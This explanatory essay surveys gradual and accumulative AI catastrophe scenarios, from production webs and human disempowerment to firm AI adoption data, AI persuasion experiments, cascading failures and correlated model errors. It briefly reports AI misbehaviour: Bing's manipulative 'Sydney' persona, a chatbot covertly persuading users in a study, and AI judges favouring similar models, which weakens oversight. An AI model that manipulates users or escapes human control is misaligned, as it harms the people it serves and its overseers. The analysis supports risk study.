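
Critch and Russell retell the story with more familiar goals. In their version, the companies learn from human business leaders to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. Almost every firm automates or closes, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Then, at a point people can hardly perceive, the web of companies begins to do more harm than good. They describe what follows as just one way it could play out. Humanity has to decide when and how to stop the companies physically, and even the best case involves decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

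They argue that the turn happens because, once the companies supply one another with everything they need, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being. To cause harm, the companies would also have to outbid people for land, water or energy, or damage things nobody owns, such as the air.

Alexander had already seen two obstacles to companies becoming independent of people. The first companies have to sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should directly or indirectly serve human demand. People should also ultimately own every company, however many funds and companies stand in between. Alexander thought that companies could lose these ties to people only by accident, for example if what each layer of companies produced differed slightly from what its customers wanted. If each of a hundred layers put 1% of its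 effort into something its customers had no use for, only about 37% of the effort in the last layer would serve human wants.

Loops could also form by accident. A company that makes mining robots from steel and one that mines steel with those robots could keep each other growing even if nobody else wanted either product. Alexander cites a small real example in which two pricing algorithms drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

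Buyers correct many such errors when they stop paying for things they do not want, so the errors most likely to last are those buyers cannot detect. Similarly, human shareholders protect people only if they can understand what a company does and replace its management. The weak step is therefore more plausible if automated companies become impossible to audit, as they do in Critch's story, than if they are merely efficient.

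Critch and Russell cite the oil industry as a precedent, since people built it and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate. It shows that an industry can resist control by society as a whole, but not that companies can escape all human control, because oil companies still have human owners and customers who benefit.

### Critch's estimates

Another reason owners might let this happen, according to *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), is that some of them would not mind. Critch calls this attitude *successionism*, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. Some people might hold it because they care only about their own goals, others because they think humanity deserves to end or regard AI as humanity's child. Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer served humans, and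 to gain power from it until they died too. The evidence is Critch's own impression, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt this way.

In the same post, Critch put the probability that humanity will not survive the development of AI at 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most tasks, and the other 50 to people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI afterwards. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050.

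These figures are one researcher's judgement, and they imply considerable pessimism about the gradual route. Critch gave humanity a 65% chance of getting past the first danger, but a 50% chance of getting past it and still going extinct later. This means that humanity would have a 77% chance of extinction even after surviving the first danger. If that 77% chance stayed the same, eliminating the first danger completely would only reduce the total risk from 85% to 77%.

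One commenter on the post asked why technology advanced enough to replace people throughout the economy would not kill them much faster through misuse or accident. Critch agreed that extinction within a decade would most likely come from a loss of control, but his 50% estimate also covers slower processes that become inevitable in the 2030s and finish by 2050. Another commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, so the difficulty would be agreeing that extinction was coming and which policies would prevent it. AI could help with both, and a slow process would leave time to use that help. This objection is a serious problem for Critch's estimate, because a minority of 1% to 10% can decide the outcome only if everyone else fails to stop it.

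### How much have companies delegated so far?

Many companies now use AI, but few have handed much over to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, in which 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of those firms, 45% used it for strategy and business development, the category closest to management, but 66% used AI only to assist with tasks. Only 2% of firms reported AI-related job losses.

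Other surveys give much higher adoption rates. One survey in a Federal Reserve comparison (2026) puts adoption at 78% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Weighting explains only part of the difference, because the Census figure rises to only 32% when weighted the same way. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that among firms with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Only 10% of the firms using AI said they used it extensively.

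The activities a production web would need most are among the least automated. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were least likely to use AI in sourcing, production and distribution. In the ONS figures, only 13% of construction firms used any AI, and only 2% of all firms used robotics. A self-sufficient group of companies would need machines to do all of this work, even if software took over the office work.

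The evidence for competitive pressure is better. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study for the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, surveyed 3,500 businesses in early 2025 and interviewed 100 of them. Many of the adopters interviewed said they used AI mainly to stay competitive, and one large company called it "imperative to survival". The adopters tended to believe that most businesses already used AI, but the survey found that 16% did. Among the firms using AI, 77% had seen no change in revenue. Fear of falling behind can evidently lead businesses to adopt AI before it has produced much of an advantage.

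*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that US firms that used AI more broadly also performed better commercially. This is a correlation, and successful firms may have more money to spend on AI.

Most of these firms still checked what AI produced. In the DSIT survey, 84% of users applied at least some human input or checking, 2% applied none, and only 7% used AI agents. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a 2026 survey by the software company Dynatrace found similar caution among more than 900 senior leaders responsible for introducing them. Quinn reports in *Only 13% of Firms Use Fully Autonomous AI* that projects were stalling because firms could not govern or validate the agents, not because they doubted the agents' value. More reliable agents would remove much of that obstacle.

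A few trials have gone much further. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop for about a month, in a trial called *Project Vend*. The shop lost money, and employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. A second phase with newer models made a profit, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation remained significant obstacles.

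By November 2026, AI agents were running three small online businesses that the start-up Skyfall AI had bought. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the company's own early results: one business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, but the agents have some control over how they are organised. After two of them kept passing the same website update back and forth, the system changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disagreements.

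Trade between agents is at an earlier stage. Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, brought together tens of thousands of them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, asked what would happen once such agents could trade with a cryptocurrency. That scenario is close to the point in version 1a where companies stop using banks.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone to approve them, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel simulated markets, researchers randomly gave some people a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, where the mean price was about $20.

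People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 participants who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker model. The study was a small pilot among volunteers with little money at stake, but the participants knew what they owned and what they wanted. Shareholders trying to judge thousands of deals between automated companies would know much less.

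## How could people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state?

The production web is a story about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence over culture and the state as well as the economy, because machines would do the work better or more cheaply in one role after another. This could happen even if no AI sought power and AI progress did not come in sudden jumps.

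The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as the economy and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them on that course. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes can drift away from what people want.
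4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "aligned" to institutions as well as AI systems, calling an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. The idea that AI would exploit bad incentives more effectively is close to Christiano's worry about proxies, but most of the argument rests on a different idea, that institutions serve people partly because they need people.

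### Explicit and implicit control

*Explicit* control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or donating to a cause. *Implicit* control works without that intention, because institutions depend on people. A factory owner who cares only about profit still needs workers who are healthy enough to turn up, and a dictator still needs soldiers who will obey. Both have to give those people something in return, whether or not they care about them.

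Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. The claim is hard to test because no economy has ever run without people, so the evidence has to come from cases where rulers or employers needed them somewhat less.

Explicit control often depends on implicit control. A strike works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money the company wants.

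In many democracies, pensioners do little paid work but have plenty of political influence, so a group can keep its power after others stop needing its labour. But pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. They are therefore weaker evidence against the argument here, which is about a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

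### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. About 60% of output goes to labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. The two figures overlap because the first counts what people spend and the second what they earn. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas wanted to earn a living, and has the money for it because somebody else wanted the buyer's own work.

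Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, workers may not have more complex jobs to move into, and most income would stop going to them.

Competition between firms is only one of the pressures to replace workers with AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing power. Employers also owe their human staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, and AI comes with few equivalent costs. If students and employers expect machines to take over an occupation soon, they may also invest less in training people for it, which would make automation more likely even if they were wrong about the timing.

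Wages might give little warning that people are losing economic influence. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last task is automated. One possible explanation is that cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, until so few remain that people are competing with machines for nearly all work. Because wages rise early in this model, rising pay would be only weak evidence against the argument.

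### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of economic influence. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. The following numbers are illustrative. They give output and income in today's money and assume the population doesn't change.

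| | Today | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total output** | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Labour income** | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| **Labour's share of output** | 60% | 12% | 12% |
| **Price of necessities** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Necessities that labour income could buy** | 60 | 120 | 40 |

In the relative case, labour income doubles but output grows tenfold, so workers' share of output falls from 60% to 12%. Companies would have much more reason to please whoever controlled the other 88%.

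The absolute case differs only in the price of necessities. If companies run by AI bid up land, energy and food until necessities cost three times as much, workers can afford a third less of them than today, even with twice the income. Entertainment and other things that machines can produce by computation might be very cheap at the same time.

People might still own the other 88%, as shareholders or through a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone a universal basic income (UBI). Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that ownership would preserve power. They cite Millidge (2025), who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. That precedent is less frightening than it may sound, because a group can lose dominance without losing its livelihood. But Kulveit and colleagues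 would count humanity permanently losing the ability to direct resources as an enormous loss of potential, even if nobody became poorer.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Some, like recipes and medical knowledge, spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed people to pass them on. This has limited their harm, because a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems can create, select and pass on culture themselves, a harmful idea could keep spreading after the people it harmed are gone.

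A case from early 2023 shows how this might begin. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data for later models. Users could then get "Sydney-like" behaviour from Llama 3.1, another company's model, with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

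AI can also offer affection, patience and understanding, which many people get too little of. Some people already have AI romantic partners, and others describe AI models as close friends. These relationships may help the people in them. However, if AI companions also become people's main advisers and sources of news, people will have less influence on one another. Opting out would become harder as more of social life took place through AI.

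People could also lose influence over culture without any visible decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the absolute version of this loss, AI systems produce culture that people cannot understand, or manipulate people so effectively that their own judgement hardly matters.

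It is also hardest to say what counts as a loss in culture, because culture shapes what people want. A generation that grew up with AI companions might sincerely prefer them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect people's welfare. That is true, but people could agree on all the facts about such a generation and still disagree about whether it had lost anything.

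### The state

States need citizens to pay taxes, fight and do administrative work. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly's argument that this need helped make states more responsive to them. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and both countries became democracies after about two generations.

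AI could weaken this dependence in three areas:

- **Taxes.** If AI produces most of a country's output, the government can live on taxes from AI profits and has less reason to invest in its citizens' education or productivity.
- **Security forces.** Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and they can overthrow a government that mistreats the population they come from, or stand aside while others do. Automated forces might do none of this, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it started.
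- **Law.** Human officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. If AI drafts and interprets the law, it could become so complicated that citizens need AI to find out what their rights are.

The closest real comparison for taxes is the *rentier state*, which gets much of its income from oil or other external sources. Citizens who pay little or no tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, which suggests that well-established institutions can survive when a government comes to need its citizens' taxes less. Even the most autocratic oil state still relies on human soldiers and officials, so AI could reduce a government's dependence on people more than oil has.

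The relative version might look like good government, with less crime, better public services and continued elections, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. In the absolute version, the state would treat people as a security risk or an inefficiency. Of the three areas, security forces probably matter most for whether the change is permanent, because citizens could in principle reverse a bad tax system or legal code if nobody could stop them by force.

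### How trouble spreads between systems

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as easily as they correct it. States regulate markets and public opinion influences governments, but companies can also use their money to influence both policy and opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades with smoking. Companies that grow rich from automation could likewise pay for lobbying against limits on AI and for advertising that makes AI more acceptable. Their influence on the state and culture would then make them richer.

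Even a well-meant attempt to restore people's share of the economy can leave them dependent on the state. Suppose a government wants to bring their share of the tenfold economy above back to 60%. People earn 120 from work, so the government has to pay them another 480, taken from the profits of AI companies. They are now ten times as rich as they are today. But if they own no stock, 80% of their income comes from the state, which no longer needs much from them in return.

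Kulveit and colleagues call this *shifting the burden*. Redistribution solves the economic problem only as long as the state keeps serving its citizens, and automation has weakened its reasons to do so. If the state no longer needs its citizens' taxes and instead pays most of their income, they lose some leverage over it and it gains leverage over them. Similarly, asking the state to regulate AI-made content gives it more control over what citizens see, and giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

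Redistribution would still help, because people without work or payments would be poor as well as powerless. But judging a remedy only by its effect on incomes would overlook the loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose their own remedies, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Their claim that the process becomes irreversible is the hardest to support with evidence, and the sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

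### Jobs and pay in late 2026

US employers do not yet seem to need far fewer people. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people stopped looking for work. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. One economist quoted by Rainey still called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one.

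The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and unfilled posts, but it may include cuts that companies blamed on AI and would have made anyway. Layoffs attributed to AI have also not risen steadily. By another firm's count, employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

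Goldman also estimated that there were 319,000 more construction jobs linked to data centres than the trend would predict. AI may therefore be creating more measurable work than it removes for now, but much of the new work will end when the buildings are finished.

The job losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August, Goldman described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Young people may be doing worse. A Stanford study found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). If companies are hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work, this could be an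 early case of the underinvestment in human skills that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

A recession would be a better test of whether AI displaces workers. A Goldman economist found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, and estimated that AI could displace one in eleven workers, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026).

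Unemployment is a poor measure of relative disempowerment, because everyone in the tenfold economy could have a job. The share of income that goes to people and the share of spending that goes to machines would be more useful measures. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of output. This is a large shift in a few years, but people still decide on the spending and expect to profit from it.

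### How much AI research does AI do?

AI developers have delegated far more work to AI than most companies have. Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's October 2026 share-sale filing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The figure reported earlier that year was 80%, in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Only a quarter of US workplaces use AI at all, according to the Census figures that Lichtenberg cites.

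AI is taking on some of the decisions about what to build, as well as writing code. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company's September post on the pace of AI development gives this figure for August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers work done under human supervision. The Next Web also describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. The two matched 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

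Research has sped up less than these percentages might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, when Claude already wrote a large majority of the code, Anthropic did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Presumably the work that people still do was slowing the rest. If so, the researchers still have implicit control because the company needs them. It would suffer if they refused to work on a project or left for a rival. This control will weaken if Claude's share of the decisions keeps growing at its 2026 rate.

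Competition is part of the reason for delegating to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to say something close to this. The filing gives less support to their view of who ends up in control, because Anthropic's founders will keep running the company through a special class of shares. For now, delegation is reducing the company's need for its engineers' labour, while a few people keep formal authority.

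### Can AI change people's minds?

To displace people in culture, AI has to be better than they are at cultural work, including persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI and people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

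The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. A gap remained even after coaching in which the debaters could practise against the AI and study what it would have said.

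The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and length. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could make, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so there was little to stop a persuader from winning with false claims.

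In the final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. In a follow-up to the policy experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

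All of these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. In the study, 3,160 Americans used a chatbot built by the researchers, first for four weeks to become familiar with it and then for another eight. During those eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a normal chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

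Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The smaller effect could easily be due to chance.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up UBI. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the users in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. Those who did see an argument didn't change their views much either. The relevant passages typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Both studies therefore suggest that AI persuades people by giving them a lot of argument at once, which is difficult to do in secret.

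Users who got the hidden arguments also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Consumer choice, one of the explicit controls that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken, still worked in this case. It would work less well for someone attached to an AI companion, or if every available chatbot leaned the same way.

These results count against the fear that a company could quietly change a population's politics by editing its chatbot's instructions. They are much less informative about slow cultural change. Everyone in the study by Velez and colleagues used a chatbot, including the comparison group, so the experiment could not detect any influence that ordinary chatbots have on all their users. Measuring that influence would take years instead of weeks and require a comparison with people who do not use AI, who are becoming harder to find.

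## How could many small failures combine into a collapse?

Unlike gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a collapse, the accumulative pathway ends in one. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Milder forms of all these harms already exist. In the story, each harm leaves society less able to cope with the others.

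### The perfect storm

| Harm | The situation in 2040 | What it plausibly makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Agreeing on what has gone wrong |
| **Insecurity** | Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories can design pathogens | Keeping essential services running |
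| **Surveillance and loss of trust** | Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do | Getting people to follow official advice |
| **Economic destabilisation** | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the world economy has split into rival blocs | Paying for repairs and cooperating across borders |
| **Rights infringement** | People censor themselves, and AI profiling singles some out unfairly | Reporting mistakes and correcting them |

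Kasirzadeh describes the harms in more detail than the links between them. One exception is a loop in which governments increase surveillance, people resist, and governments respond with even more surveillance.

The final collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, which AI manipulation had already made unstable, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation make them unwilling to believe anyone who tries to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors because conditions are so volatile. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

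One objection is that humanity has recovered from earlier collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains why a collapse might leave no healthy region to help the rest, but not why survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries. The world also recovered from much of COVID's economic damage within a few years. The scenario therefore explains how a global catastrophe could happen better than it explains why the damage would be permanent.

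### Is the final shock a decisive event?

The attack in the story blacks out three continents, which is a large disturbance, so a sceptic could say the story describes a decisive catastrophe after a long build-up.

Kasirzadeh does not answer this directly, but the paper suggests two replies. First, the attack itself results from accumulation. It is "a culmination of the escalating cybersecurity threats", made possible by years of insecure devices and increasingly sophisticated attacks. Second, the two pathways differ in how a shock becomes a collapse. In the accumulative pathway, many AI systems each damage some parts of society, and the damage interacts until society can no longer correct itself, whereas in the decisive pathway one superintelligent system pushes every part of society in the same direction.

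The second reply is better, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a shock of size $x$ or larger is $1/x$ each year, and society can recover from any shock smaller than 1,000. The chance of a collapse is then 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. If accumulated harms reduce the limit from 1,000 to 100, the chance rises to 1% a year, or about 63% over a century, even though shocks are no more common. A large shock would still trigger the collapse, but most of the risk would have come from the lost resilience.

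The distinction matters for prevention because better-defended power grids would stop this attack, but a pandemic or a banking crisis might bring down the same fragile society a few years later. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that an existing model of how humanity might survive AI needs to allow for more kinds of mechanism.

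However, resilience is much harder to measure than an attack. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful by arguing that the complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine. But Kasirzadeh leaves open which warning signs would show that a society was near a threshold, and calls for simulations to test the idea. Until those signs are identified, a government cannot tell whether its society is closer to 1,000 or 100.

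### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general account of how small faults become disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. *Tight coupling* means that each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack to stop the process or find a substitute.

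A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage. Universities are complex, but there is usually time to fix a timetabling mistake. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. A nuclear plant has both properties, and they require opposite kinds of management. Its complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while its tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

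The US stock market had both properties on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. According to the US market regulators' joint report, an investment fund started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few new buyers. The futures lost more than 5% of their value in under five minutes.

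The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically because prices looked wrong, which removed buyers while prices were falling. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. A five-second automatic halt in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and by three o'clock, about a quarter of an hour later, most prices were close to normal.

The fund's program used trading volume to estimate how much selling the market could absorb, and the estimate failed once other machines began passing the same contracts back and forth. It was sensible for any one trading firm to pause during strange conditions, but it did harm when many paused together. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel, so even deliberate wrongdoing was only part of the cause.

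The crash is only weak evidence for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a pause of a few seconds was enough to break the loop and the rest of the economy carried on. A collapse would require similar loops to run through electricity, finance and communications with no one able to pause them.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch suggests that slack might disappear partly because people often fix problems in a tightly coupled system by adding more tight couplings, so that building such systems becomes self-sustaining too. Critch also thinks AI developers should learn from high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which operate dangerous technology with few accidents. Their record counts against the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it depends on training and discipline within a single chain of command, which a market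 lacks.

### The flash war

In the story Critch calls *flash war*, a faulty AI monitoring system sets two countries at war. Critch accepts that this is an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But the deterrence policy is also to blame, since a false alarm is fatal only because each side has promised to annihilate the other, neither trusts the other, and they have no way to de-escalate.

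Suppose two countries each have an attack detector that raises one convincing false alarm per century on average, and every such alarm starts a war. The chance of war over fifty years is about 63%. Making both detectors ten times as reliable would reduce it to about 10%, and so would adding a check that catches nine out of ten false alarms. Doing both would reduce it to about 1%.

People have sometimes provided that check. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. In Critch's version with people in the loop, officials have standing instructions to retaliate, which removes this protection. A government might give such instructions because an enemy that expects hesitation is harder to deter. Each country therefore has a reason to keep its check weak unless its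 rival strengthens its own, even though a stronger check would make a mistaken attack less likely.

Slower wars leave more time for someone to propose peace. Critch thinks this might make extinction less likely than in a flash war, but does not rule it out. In a long world war, each side could reluctantly keep building autonomous weapons until there were few people left to defend.

### When the backups share a flaw

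Engineers usually protect against failure by adding backups. This works well if the backups fail independently, but much less well if they are vulnerable to a *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail at once because they share a flaw or a supplier, or are hit by the same shock.

Imagine ten AI systems that can each do the same essential job, and suppose each one fails in 1% of months. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is

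$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

which is low enough to ignore. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared flaw that hits all ten together. Write $p$ for the monthly chance that a given system fails and $\beta$ for the share of its failures with a common cause. Then

$$P(\text{all ten fail}) \approx \beta p = 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | All ten fail in a given month | All ten fail together at least once in ten years |
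|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| **1%** | 1 in 10,000 | About 1.2% |
| **10%** | 1 in 1,000 | About 11% |

When failures have a common cause, the approximation no longer depends on the number of systems. Ten more backups with the same flaw would not change the 11%. An analyst who tested each system separately would see nothing unusual, because each would still fail in 1% of months.

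Such failures already happen with ordinary software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals that otherwise had little to do with one another. Most services recovered within days, partly because people could still repair the machines by hand.

AI models from different suppliers also share weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came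 from different companies and had different designs.

That makes it harder to use one AI system to check another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more alike as they grow more capable. Neither study gives a value for $\beta$. Two models can share a weakness for years without failing together, because something also has to expose it in both at once. But the results are evidence against assuming that ten AI systems are safe because they come from ten companies.

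### Does a team of safe agents behave safely?

Trouble can also arise from the way AI systems work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both on the test set, which had 28 sepsis cases among 100 simulated patients. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The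 agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to lower the cost.

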